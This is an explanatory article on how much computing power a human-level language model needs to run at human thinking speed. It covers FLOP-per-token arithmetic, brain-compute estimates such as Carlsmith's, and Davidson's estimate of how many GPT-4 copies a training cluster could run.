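# How much computing power it takes to run a human-level language model at human thinking speed

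## What is being estimated, and the arithmetic behind it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run on specialised chips and use a fairly predictable amount of arithmetic for each word they write. If somebody builds a language model that can do a human professional's intellectual work, it should therefore be possible to estimate how many chips one copy needs to think as fast as a person. Forecasters mostly want this number so they can estimate how many copies could run at once. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the simplest version of this calculation, which divides the available computing power by the amount that one artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can do) needs to get the AGI population.

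The effect of a human-level model depends heavily on the size of that population. A model that needs a big data centre for each copy would change very little at first, but one that needs little computing power per copy would change a great deal. *Counting AGIs* points out that the United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, so a hundred million AGIs of ordinary productivity would come close to adding a second American workforce. AI research is more sensitive to the number of copies because so few people do it now (the essay says thousands to tens of thousands). Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a blog post about how quickly AI might improve, claims that a lab whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000 times, and might then reach vastly superhuman systems in under a year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation,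 also converts a stock of computing power into "digital worker" equivalents, but more cautiously.

The number of chips also determines the cost of running the model. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 when a software engineer does it and that the same job costs $1 to $10 when OpenAI's GPT-5 does it. The comparison covers only tasks that GPT-5 can already do.

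Nobody knows how large a human-level language model would be, and people disagree about whether existing models should count as one. The estimates are therefore of how much hardware a human-level model would need if it had a given size. Calculating the hardware is mostly multiplication, and it's worth getting right before arguing about the size.

### Tokens, parameters and operations

A language model handles text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. Ten tokens per second is therefore about 7.5 words per second, or 450 words per minute. The model is a neural network, which can be treated here as a long series of tables of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called parameters or weights, and they ordinarily stay fixed afterwards. To generate text, a computer runs the text so far through the whole series, multiplying and adding as it goes. Each run, called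 a forward pass, ordinarily produces one new token.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of parameters. The parameters used for a given token are called active. *Counting AGIs* repeats the common belief that GPT-4 has 1.76 trillion parameters, of which perhaps a tenth are active at a time. If that is right, an estimate that uses all 1.76 trillion overstates the computation per token tenfold.

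A FLOP is one operation on floating-point numbers (the computer's version of decimals), and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Each token takes some number of FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, just as distance is measured in miles and speed in miles per hour. Papers don't always keep the two units separate. For example, *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) expands FLOPS as "Floating Point Operations Per Second" but uses it for the total computation needed to answer a prompt. Context usually shows which one an author means, but it is worth checking.

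The relevant chips are accelerators, which are built for neural-network arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 is a standard example. *How fast can an LLM go?*, an engineer's online walk-through of these calculations, gives its peak speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's datasheet lists twice that speed, which the chip can reach only with "sparsity", meaning that it can skip half of the weights because they are zeros. Ordinary models don't meet that condition, so people who do these calculations usually halve the datasheet figure.

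### Why a token costs two operations per parameter

Almost all the work in a forward pass consists of multiplying a table of weights (a matrix) by a list of numbers (a vector). A tiny case shows the cost. Let the incoming vector be (4, 5, 6), and let the matrix have two rows of weights, (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 1). Each row produces one output:

- 2×4 + 1×5 + 3×6 = 31
- 1×4 + 2×5 + 1×6 = 20

Each of the six weights requires one multiplication and one addition to a running total, which makes 12 operations. Strictly, there are only four additions, because the first product in each row has nothing to be added to, but the difference is negligible in a real model, where rows are thousands of numbers long. Each weight takes about two operations whatever the size of the matrix, so a model with N active parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token.

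The usual reference for this rule is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues. They counted the operations in a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and got 2N plus a term that grows with the length of the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, contains the same count of one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so the count comes to 350 billion FLOP per token.

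A transformer also rescales its vectors, adds constants and applies various curves to the results, but these operations add little to the total. Their number grows with the length of the vector, while the work in a matrix product grows with the number of weights, which is roughly the length squared. With vectors of 8,192 numbers, a single square matrix holds 67 million weights, while rescaling a vector takes some small multiple of 8,192 operations. Attention, the step that compares each new token with the earlier ones, is the only addition that can become large. Its share was typically under 10 percent in the models that the GPT-3 paper covers, though it rises with longer texts. Counting every weight would slightly overstate the computation, because the computer looks up entries in the table that turns tokens into vectors at the start instead of multiplying by it. Kaplan and colleagues leave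 this table out of N.

Training takes three times as much computation per token as running the model. During training, the computer runs each token forward through the network, then works backward to calculate how to change the weights. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, explains why the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. For every matrix, the computer has to calculate how the error depends on the weights, so it can adjust them, and how the error depends on the matrix's inputs, so it can carry the calculation back to the previous layer. Each of these calculations is a matrix product about as large as the one in the forward pass. So there are 2 operations per parameter going forward and 4 going back, or 6 in all. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, uses the same factor of 6 to estimate training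 compute.

A trained model that only reads and writes text has no backward pass, so the factor is 2. Some forum estimates of the computing power needed to run an AGI use 6 per parameter for each forward pass, presumably because "6N" is the better-known formula. This makes their results three times too high. The error is small in a field where estimates differ by factors of hundreds, but it is easy to avoid.

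Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token in a very large body of text, while generation takes about 2 per token, which is also why forecasters expect many copies of a model to run at once rather than one. By the figures in *Counting AGIs*, training GPT-3 took as much arithmetic as generating about 900 billion tokens with it. At 10 tokens per second, a single copy would need more than 2,800 years to generate that many. An organisation that can train a model in a few months therefore already has enough computing power to run very many copies.

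### Reading and generating

The 2N rule applies both to tokens that a model reads and to tokens that it writes. Levi therefore computes the FLOP needed for a request by adding the prompt tokens to the generated tokens and multiplying the total by the FLOP per token. However, reading and writing tokens differ greatly in timing.

When a model reads a prompt (prefill), all the tokens are available at once, so the chips can process them in parallel. When it writes (decode), each token depends on the ones before it, so the forward passes have to run one after another. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) expresses this difference as depth, the length of the longest chain of steps that must wait for each other. Reading a prompt adds the depth of one forward pass, and each generated token adds the depth of another. A thousand-token prompt and a thousand-token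 answer therefore take about the same arithmetic, but the answer requires a thousand passes in sequence and the prompt only one.

A FLOP count alone underestimates how long a model takes to write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open model, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. In theory, the rack needs about 1 millisecond of arithmetic to read an 8,000-token prompt, but at least 868 milliseconds to write a 1,000-token answer. Writing takes longer because the chips have to fetch 500 gigabytes of weights from memory for each new token, and they do very little arithmetic with those weights before fetching them again.

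The remedy is to process many users' sequences together in a batch, so that each reading of the weights is shared by all of them. In Epoch AI's example, a larger batch raises total output until about 870 users share the rack, at which point the chips' arithmetic speed becomes the limit.

Writing is the phase that matters most for human-level thinking, because a language model that reasons before it answers does so by generating tokens one after another, whether or not anyone reads them. When people talk about a model "thinking at human speed", they are referring to this slow phase, so it is largely irrelevant that a chip can process a whole book in seconds.

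### From a model's size to an hourly bill

With these pieces, the estimate is a chain of three formulas:

- FLOP/s needed = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second
- accelerators = FLOP/s needed ÷ (peak FLOP/s per accelerator × utilisation)
- dollars per hour = accelerators × hourly price of one accelerator

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak that does useful work, but authors use similar names for different measurements of it. Epoch AI assumed 5 to 30 percent in its estimate of OpenAI's digital workers. Its later analysis of token supply got 65 percent by fitting calculations to 111 benchmark runs, but that figure applies only to the periods when arithmetic is the bottleneck. *How fast can an LLM go?* reports that most real systems reach 20 to 50 percent of a maximum that already accounts for slow memory. Using 65 percent in the second formula for a model that spends most of its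 time waiting for memory would greatly underestimate the number of chips needed.

The second formula also assumes that many copies share the hardware. A copy here is one running stream of a model's thought, with its own text so far. The formula gives each copy's share of the hardware, which can be a small fraction of one chip. But a large model's weights have to fit in memory, so the smallest installation that runs even one copy can be much bigger than that share.

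Two hypothetical models, each generating 10 tokens per second, show how much the required computing power depends on the assumed model size. Model A is dense and has 100 trillion parameters, about one for each synapse (connection between nerve cells) in a human brain. Model B is a mixture of experts with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active. Model B resembles models that companies already run. Its total parameter count matches Kimi K2.6's, and its active count equals the low end of Epoch AI's guess of 50 to 300 billion for GPT-5.

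| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 100 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Active parameters | 100 trillion | 50 billion |
| FLOP per token | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹¹ |
| FLOP/s at 10 tokens per second | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹² |

Model A needs 2,000 times as much arithmetic as Model B. It is 100 times larger, and the remaining factor of 20 arises because Model B uses only 5 percent of its parameters for any given token. Model A requires about the peak speed of a single H100, which seems surprisingly low for a network with as many weights as a brain has synapses. This estimate covers only arithmetic, not the memory needed to hold 100 trillion weights.

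The size of a human-level model could fall outside the range between A and B. It could be larger than A if a parameter does less than a synapse, or smaller than B if current models waste most of their capacity.

### What "human speed" can mean

The other input, the rate of 10 tokens per second, is problematic because "human thinking speed" has at least three meanings, and they give different rates.

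The most literal sense is the speed of a single stream, meaning how many tokens per second one copy produces compared with how fast words go through a person's head. Models A and B run at 10 tokens per second in this sense.

Another way to compare a model with a person is by daily output. Epoch AI puts human thought at about 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour working day. A model running around the clock at 10 tokens per second produces 864,000 tokens a day, as much as about three and a half such workers. Even at 3 tokens per second, it produces slightly more in a day than one worker, although it is slower than the worker at any given moment.

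Speed can also be judged by how long the model takes to finish a job, which depends heavily on how many tokens it uses. Epoch AI uses tasks from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. On tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, which would take about 3 to 28 hours at 10 tokens per second. To finish within the hour, it would have to run at 28 to 280 tokens per second. Epoch AI thinks the comparison is reversed for some work, such as translation, where GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

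Forecasters often combine these meanings, which is harmless for some purposes. *Counting AGIs* suggests that one AI worker running ten times as fast as a person may be more like ten workers, and this is true when comparing total output with the size of a workforce. But the two aren't equivalent for a long chain of reasoning in which every step needs the one before. Ten mathematicians can't finish a proof in a tenth of the time by each taking a page. It is therefore better to give the number of copies and their speed separately. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, does this when it projects about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second. Epoch AI instead bases its count of digital workers on tokens per day, and acknowledges in a footnote that this glosses over how fast the systems run.

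### Three places to start

Forecasters mostly accept the chain of formulas but disagree widely about the inputs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's hardware for running models can do around 10²⁵ FLOP per day. If a human-equivalent worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a well-known estimate for the brain, this is enough for about 100,000 workers. By counting tokens instead, Epoch AI gets 7 million workers from the same hardware, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million.

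There are three ways to make the estimate. The first is to estimate how many operations per second a brain performs, or how many would be enough to do what a brain does, and assume that a human-level machine needs about as many. The second is to multiply the computation a language model needs per token by the rate at which people read, speak or think in words. The third is to estimate how many tokens a model has to use to do the work a person does in an hour.

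## The first view: measure the machine against the brain

The human brain is the one system everybody agrees has human-level ability, so its computation must be enough for human-level work, even if nobody understands how the brain does it. If we could measure how many operations the brain does per second, we would know an amount of computing power that is enough, without guessing how many parameters a human-level language model needs. We wouldn't need a token rate either, because a computer that did the same operations at the same rate would think at human speed.

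*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to find this number. Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI systems might match people at various tasks. After consulting more than 30 experts, he concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. He gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. The second figure is a million times the first, so the estimate is very uncertain.

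Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough, which may be more than the minimum needed. He compares the problem to building a bridge when you know of only one existing bridge. You can count its bricks and be confident that the same number would do, but you won't learn how few a better engineer could use. His estimate also assumes the right software, which he warns may be very hard to create. It assumes too that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough, so you can't tell from his FLOP/s figure alone which actual computer would do the job.

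### Counting spikes

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the FLOP/s a computer needs to imitate the brain's parts closely enough to reproduce the brain's abilities. Neurons (nerve cells) communicate mainly by spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. A spike travels down a fibre to the neuron's synapses, where it releases chemicals that push the next neuron towards or away from firing. Processes inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out most of the chemistry.

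The core of the method is one multiplication:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, the middle of this range is 10¹⁵.

Carlsmith relies on Lennie's 2003 calculation of how much energy spikes use, which gives an average rate of 0.16 spikes per second for neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. By the same calculation, an average of 1.8 per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Several older estimates used about 100 per second, which some neurons can reach in bursts, but the brain doesn't have enough energy to sustain that as an average. Direct recordings tend to give higher rates than Lennie's calculation, but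 electrodes probably pick up busy neurons more often than quiet ones.

The low figure of 1 FLOP per spike comes from treating a synapse as a stored number, its weight. When a spike arrives, the computer adds the weight to a running total for the receiving neuron. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The addition doesn't have to be very precise either, since the evidence suggests that a synapse's strength carries only a few bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. The high figure of 100 FLOP allows for synapses being more complicated than this. For example, a spike's effect rises and fades over milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate, one of the more detailed ones, includes 40 FLOP to reproduce that curve.

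A model of the brain also has to compute when each neuron fires, which may take about as much computing power as modeling the synapses. There are only about 10¹¹ neurons, thousands of times fewer than there are synapses, but the computer may have to check each neuron a thousand times a second, while a synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives. The total depends on the neuron model. The simple function that artificial neural networks use, computed every 10 milliseconds, takes 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that reproduces most known firing patterns takes about 10¹⁵. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 10¹⁷, and Carlsmith thinks that this much detail is overkill.

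He also counts the computation needed for learning, because a machine that fully matched the brain would have to learn new tasks too. New synapses grow too rarely to add much. Changing the weights of existing ones could add more, but the learning rules that neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers use mostly multiply the computation a fixed network needs by a small factor. He settles on at most 100 FLOP per spike, which keeps learning within the same range. He argues that the brain's other signals, such as hormones and the activity of non-neuronal cells, are mostly slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes. Non-neuronal cells are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only 3 percent as much energy.

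### Why the count could be far off

This calculation assumes that an inactive synapse requires no computation. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond and 1 FLOP per update, that requires 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, before any allowance for complexity. Carlsmith thinks that counting only active synapses is right in principle, since the task doesn't seem to require arithmetic on zeros. But the choice between the two methods alone changes his estimate by a factor of a thousand or more.

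A single neuron may also do much more than add up its inputs. Its dendrites, the branches that receive signals, can produce spikes of their own and combine nearby inputs in complicated ways. To measure this complexity, Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks in 2020 to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. They needed a seven-layer network, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to run. If all 10¹¹ neurons needed that much, the brain would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the simulation, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

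This is the best evidence for a very high number, but it doesn't show that the brain uses all this complexity. The network had to predict individual spikes to the millisecond, which the brain's tasks may not require, and a more thorough search might find a smaller network. Carlsmith adds that a system can take a lot of computing power to predict without being able to do anything useful with its complexity, as with a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast but can't run software.

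There is also a good argument that the method overcounts. Carlsmith applies it to a V100, an Nvidia chip whose capacity is known. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, which switch around 10⁹ times a second. Allowing one FLOP each time a transistor switches gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip delivers about 10¹⁴. The estimate is 200,000 times too high because it counts parts at too low a level. The same error could arise with neurons. In some local networks of thousands of neurons, the activity varies along only about ten independent dimensions, which suggests that many neurons jointly represent one quantity. A digital computer doesn't need that redundancy to average out noise, so it might store the quantity once.

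Neuroscientists don't yet know which of these errors is bigger. They have had a wiring map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but they still have no simulation that behaves like the real worm in a wide range of situations. They don't know enough about what the neurons do, and this seems to be a bigger obstacle than a lack of computing power.

### Other ways to measure a brain

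The mechanistic count depends heavily on the level of detail. The functional method avoids this problem by ignoring the parts. It takes a piece of the brain whose job a computer can already do, estimates how much computing power the job requires, and scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988 with the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye that begins to process images. He estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with 10⁹ calculations per second, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Eric Drexler's 2019 version uses neural networks for the comparison. A speech-recognition system that performed about as well as people ran on roughly 10⁹ FLOP/s. If the same work occupies a thousandth of a brain, the whole brain comes to 10¹² FLOP/s. Drexler's other examples gave higher figures, and he concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough.

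Scaling up from one part of the brain to the whole is difficult because nobody knows what fraction of the brain recognises speech, and the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain. It's also hard to know whether the computer does everything that part of the brain does. Some recent neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells need far more computing power than Moravec's figure would allow. Carlsmith therefore gives the functional method less weight, though he takes estimates from the visual cortex as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't much too low.

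The limit method estimates the most computation the brain's energy supply could support. In physics, Landauer's principle sets a minimum on the heat released by erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Anders Sandberg's 2016 calculation, which assumes a lower energy per bit, gives about 2 × 10²². The brain is probably far below both ceilings, because it spends a lot of energy on other jobs, such as moving signals from place to place. The limit also applies only to erasing bits, and physics allows some computation without erasure. Still, Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be above the ceiling, partly because the other methods give much lower estimates.

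The communication method starts from how much information the brain's connections carry. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimated the brain's communication capacity in the units engineers use to rank supercomputers on communication-heavy tasks. It then multiplied that estimate by the ratio of arithmetic to communication in a few existing computers, about 600 FLOP for each signal passed along a connection, and got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The ratio comes from how people have built computers, and there's no obvious reason a brain should share it. Carlsmith mentions the method mainly to encourage further work and says he hasn't vetted its results.

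Many published brain estimates multiply synapses by spike rate and differ only in their inputs, so they aren't independent evidence for a number near 10¹⁵. If the method is wrong, all of them are wrong. In 1999, for example, Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each and got 2 × 10¹⁶. Other estimates are of the computing power needed to emulate a brain at a chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 study gives figures from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a model of whole populations of neurons, to 10⁴³, for a model of individual molecules. The detail behind the high figures is relevant to preserving a particular person's mind, but not to building a machine that only has to write a legal brief.

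### Operations per second or synapses as parameters

There are two ways to get from the brain to a computing requirement, and people often mix them up. You can estimate the brain's FLOP/s directly, as the mechanistic method does. Or you can treat each synapse as one parameter of a language model and calculate what a model of that size costs to run:

- from the brain's operations: FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike
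- from a brain-sized model: FLOP/s = synapses × 2 × tokens per second

Model A comes from the second formula, and its 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 10 tokens per second is only twice Carlsmith's best guess. This looks like a striking confirmation, but it isn't one. Both formulas start from the number of synapses, so they share that input and any error in it. The remaining factors then have to match, and whether they do depends on which values you pick. With 10¹⁴ synapses:

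| From the brain's operations | FLOP/s | From a brain-sized model | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 spikes per second, 1 FLOP each | 10¹³ | 1 token per second | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1 spike per second, 20 FLOP each | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 10 tokens per second | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1 spike per second, 100 FLOP each | 10¹⁶ | 100 tokens per second | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

The results agree when the spike rate times the FLOP per spike is 20, and nothing in biology requires that. The rate of 10 tokens per second is based on how fast people handle words, while the spike rate is based on how much energy neurons can use. With 1 token per second and 100 FLOP per spike instead, the two methods disagree by a factor of 50.

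The two calculations also describe very different machines. Model A is dense, so it uses every parameter ten times a second. A spike reaches a typical synapse between once a second and once every ten seconds. Model A therefore uses each parameter 10 to 100 times as often as a brain uses a typical synapse. It fits within the mechanistic range only because each use takes just 2 FLOP.

Mixing up the methods can produce errors. An estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain already includes the speed of thought, so multiplying it by a token rate counts that speed twice. If you instead treat synapses as parameters, you need a token rate and must assume that a parameter does about as much as a synapse. Direct estimates of the brain's FLOP/s need neither, but they must assume something about what a spike does.

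Model B needs only 10¹² FLOP/s, a thousandth of Carlsmith's best guess and a tenth of the bottom of his mechanistic range. This doesn't rule it out as a human-level model, because he estimated how much computing power is enough, not the minimum needed. But anyone who thinks something like Model B could do a professional's work has to believe, as some people do, that software can work with far less computation than a count of spikes suggests.

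### Could a gaming PC be enough?

The best-developed argument on AI forums for a lower number is that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a conservative ceiling for a human-level AGI, once researchers have had a few years to make the software efficient. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, peaks at roughly that speed. If the claim is right, controlling who runs such a system would be nearly impossible, because people already have the hardware at home.

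The first step is to lower the mechanistic estimate. The figure of 10¹⁵ synapses seems to come partly from assuming that every neuron has thousands of synapses, as the large neurons of the cortex do, so 10¹⁴ is a better guess. At a spike rate of 0.1 to 1 per second, that gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second. One FLOP for each should be plenty, since on some theories a dendrite does little more than check whether several inputs have arrived together, which is simpler than a floating-point addition.

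The next and more important step in the argument is that a programmer who understood the brain's learning method would write it directly for a silicon chip instead of simulating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. Even a 3-gigahertz PC struggled to imitate its hardware perfectly in real time, but rougher imitations played the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The forum argument allows a factor of perhaps 100 for this kind of saving, a number it presents as a guess. That would lower the requirement from 10¹⁴ to 10¹² FLOP/s, the same as Model B.

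Critics accept much of the spike count but object to comparing it with a graphics card's advertised speed. A card reaches that speed only when it multiplies dense tables, in which nearly every entry matters. The brain's connections are sparse: most possible connections don't exist, and most of those that do are silent at any moment. One critic estimates that a card would have to fill in the missing connections with zeros, making 10¹⁵ entries, and update them all 100 times a second. That would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to do what the brain does with 10¹⁴ operations a second.

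Memory is just as serious a problem. A chip running one stream of thought has to fetch about a byte of data for each operation. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, that means 10¹⁴ bytes per second. The RTX 4090 can fetch about 10¹², so the job would take about a hundred cards. The weights also have to fit in memory. Another critic counts 68 trillion synapses at one byte each, which is 68 terabytes, while the card has 24 gigabytes.

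Defenders of the lower number reply that a synapse isn't a unit of storage in this sense, and that an adult brain may hold only about 10 gigabytes of information. They estimate this in two ways. First, perhaps a tenth of the cortex stores the sort of knowledge that language models also have, such as vocabulary and facts about celebrities. Judging by those models, this knowledge might compress to about a gigabyte, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. Second, a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 gigabytes, and that rate seems generous. An RTX 4090 could read 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second.

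The reply works only if the estimate of 10 gigabytes is about right. At 100 gigabytes, another figure raised in the debate, the information would no longer fit on the card, and even a card with more memory at the same bandwidth could read it all only ten times a second. That might still be fast enough for human-speed thought if each thought needs only a small part of what a person knows, but the software would then have to select the right part to fetch. The brain probably doesn't search its whole memory for every thought, since people often need a reminder before they recall something.

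A deeper objection is that compact storage requires extra arithmetic. A dense model stores its knowledge in few parameters and has to use all of them for every token, whereas a brain spreads its knowledge over many synapses and uses only a few at a time. If that's right, you can't combine the brain's low operation count with a language model's small size, because reducing one increases the other.

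GPT-3, which uses 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, offers a rough test. Suppose a tenth of the brain handles language and concepts, and a thought takes 0.3 seconds. If the whole brain runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the thought requires 3 × 10¹² FLOP, about nine times as much as a GPT-3 token. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the two require about the same. If the brain's huge number of synapses were there to save arithmetic, we would expect it to get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does, and there's no sign of that here. However, the comparison treats a GPT-3 token as equal to a third of a second of human thought, and one could reasonably argue that the thought is worth more. The brain also learned language from perhaps a thousand times less text, and its extra synapses may help with that instead.

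The ceiling could also be too low because of learning. Another estimate in the same debate is that learning takes about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, mostly because the chemistry that adjusts a synapse seems to involve several interacting quantities that change within hundredths of a second. With 10¹⁴ synapses, that gives 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The ceiling's defenders answer that the brain uses nearly all its spikes to apply what it already knows rather than to learn, though nobody has measured this.

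The case for 10¹⁴ as a count of useful operations is fairly good, since it requires only modest changes to Carlsmith's inputs. The case for the gaming PC is much weaker, because it requires an algorithm that is as capable as the brain's, small enough to fit in a card's memory and regular enough to run at the card's full speed. Nobody has shown that one algorithm can be all three. The same problem affects any comparison between a brain estimate and a chip's peak speed, so one H100 might not be able to run two brains even though its peak is about twice the usual estimate for the brain.

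### How forecasters adjust the figure

Despite these problems, forecasters still use the brain as a reference point because it gives them a number that doesn't depend on any particular AI system. A January 2026 paper on digital minds uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The economic model GATE also starts from the brain, but multiplies the requirement by 10 to 100 to allow for the brain's efficiency. If the starting point is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, this gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

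Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's hardware could run about 100,000 brain-equivalent workers. With GATE's correction, it could run only 1,000 to 10,000. Evolution had a very long time to make brains efficient, and engineers may not match it soon, so it's reasonable to adjust the compute requirement upwards. But the forum argument supports a downward adjustment of about the same size, on the grounds that a programmer can skip the workarounds that biology needs. Both adjustments are guesses about software that nobody has written, and together they widen the range for the brain-based requirement to about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

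## The second view: multiply a language model's cost per token by a human word rate

Language models already exist, and people know roughly how much computation they take to run, whereas brain estimates depend on software that nobody has written. If the first human-level systems descend from these models, you can look up or extrapolate the number of active parameters, double it to get the FLOP per token, and multiply by the number of tokens a person processes per second. People and language models also both produce words, so the human side of the calculation can come from facts about reading and speaking instead of guesses about synapses.

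The assumption that AGI will resemble today's language models is fairly plausible. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei expects very capable AI to be similar in form to them. He runs Anthropic, which sells such models, but many people with no financial stake agree with him. The method also works if AGI turns out to be several language models joined by other software, because the models would still do most of the arithmetic. People who expect a completely different design have no reason to accept the method.

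### 300,000 copies of GPT-4

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy did the best-known version of this calculation for the Planned Obsolescence blog in 2023. He asked how many copies of GPT-4 OpenAI could run on the computers it had used to train it:

- Training took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, so the cluster delivered 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.
- GPT-4 has perhaps 500 billion parameters, so each token costs 10¹² FLOP.
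- The cluster can therefore generate 3 million tokens per second.
- At 10 tokens per second for each human equivalent, that makes 300,000 copies.

OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's size, so Davidson inferred it from DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling rule, which says that for a fixed amount of training compute, the best model comes from using about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Training takes 6 operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters needs 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations. Setting this equal to GPT-4's estimated 3 × 10²⁵ training operations gives 500 billion parameters. (*Counting AGIs* prints the formula with a 2 instead of a 6, which would give about 870 billion.) Epoch AI now estimates that the training run used 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would lower Davidson's answer to about 250,000 copies.

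He chose 10 tokens per second as a deliberately high estimate of everything a person writes, says and thinks. In an interview he said 10 words per second, which is about 13 tokens, but a difference of a third hardly matters here.

A more serious problem is that the cluster reached 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s during training, and chips usually perform fewer useful operations per second when generating text. Davidson's answer is therefore closer to an upper limit for that cluster than to what OpenAI could have run in practice.

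His figures come to 10¹³ FLOP/s per copy, which is 10 times what Model B needs and 1/200 of what Model A needs. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4's training cluster could run 3 million copies of Model B or 1,500 of Model A.

### Why bigger models can mean more copies

You might expect the number of copies to fall as models get bigger and more expensive to run. Davidson expected the opposite, and the reason is easiest to see if you write out the whole calculation. Let N be the number of active parameters, D the number of training tokens, T the length of the training run in seconds and r the human rate in tokens per second. Then:

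copies = (6 × N × D ÷ T) ÷ (2 × N × r) = 3D ÷ (T × r)

The number of parameters, N, cancels out. A model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as much computation per token, but its developer also needed a cluster ten times as powerful to train it on the same text in the same time. The number of copies the training cluster can run therefore depends on the amount of training text. For GPT-4, Davidson's assumptions give 10 trillion training tokens. Three times that number, divided by 10 million seconds of training and by 10 tokens per second for each copy, is 300,000 copies.

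Under Chinchilla scaling, developers increase parameters and training text together. If training compute grows by a factor of 100, the model has 10 times as many parameters and is trained on 10 times as much text. The compute per token and the number of copies both rise with the square root of training compute. Davidson assumed that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each use 100 times as much training compute as the model before it, so he expected 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

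Training Model A by the 20-to-1 rule would take 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 40,000 times Davidson's figure for GPT-4. A cluster that could finish this training in 100 days could then run almost 70 million copies of Model A at 10 tokens per second. Even if a human-level model has to be enormous, the first developer to train one will probably be able to run many copies of it.

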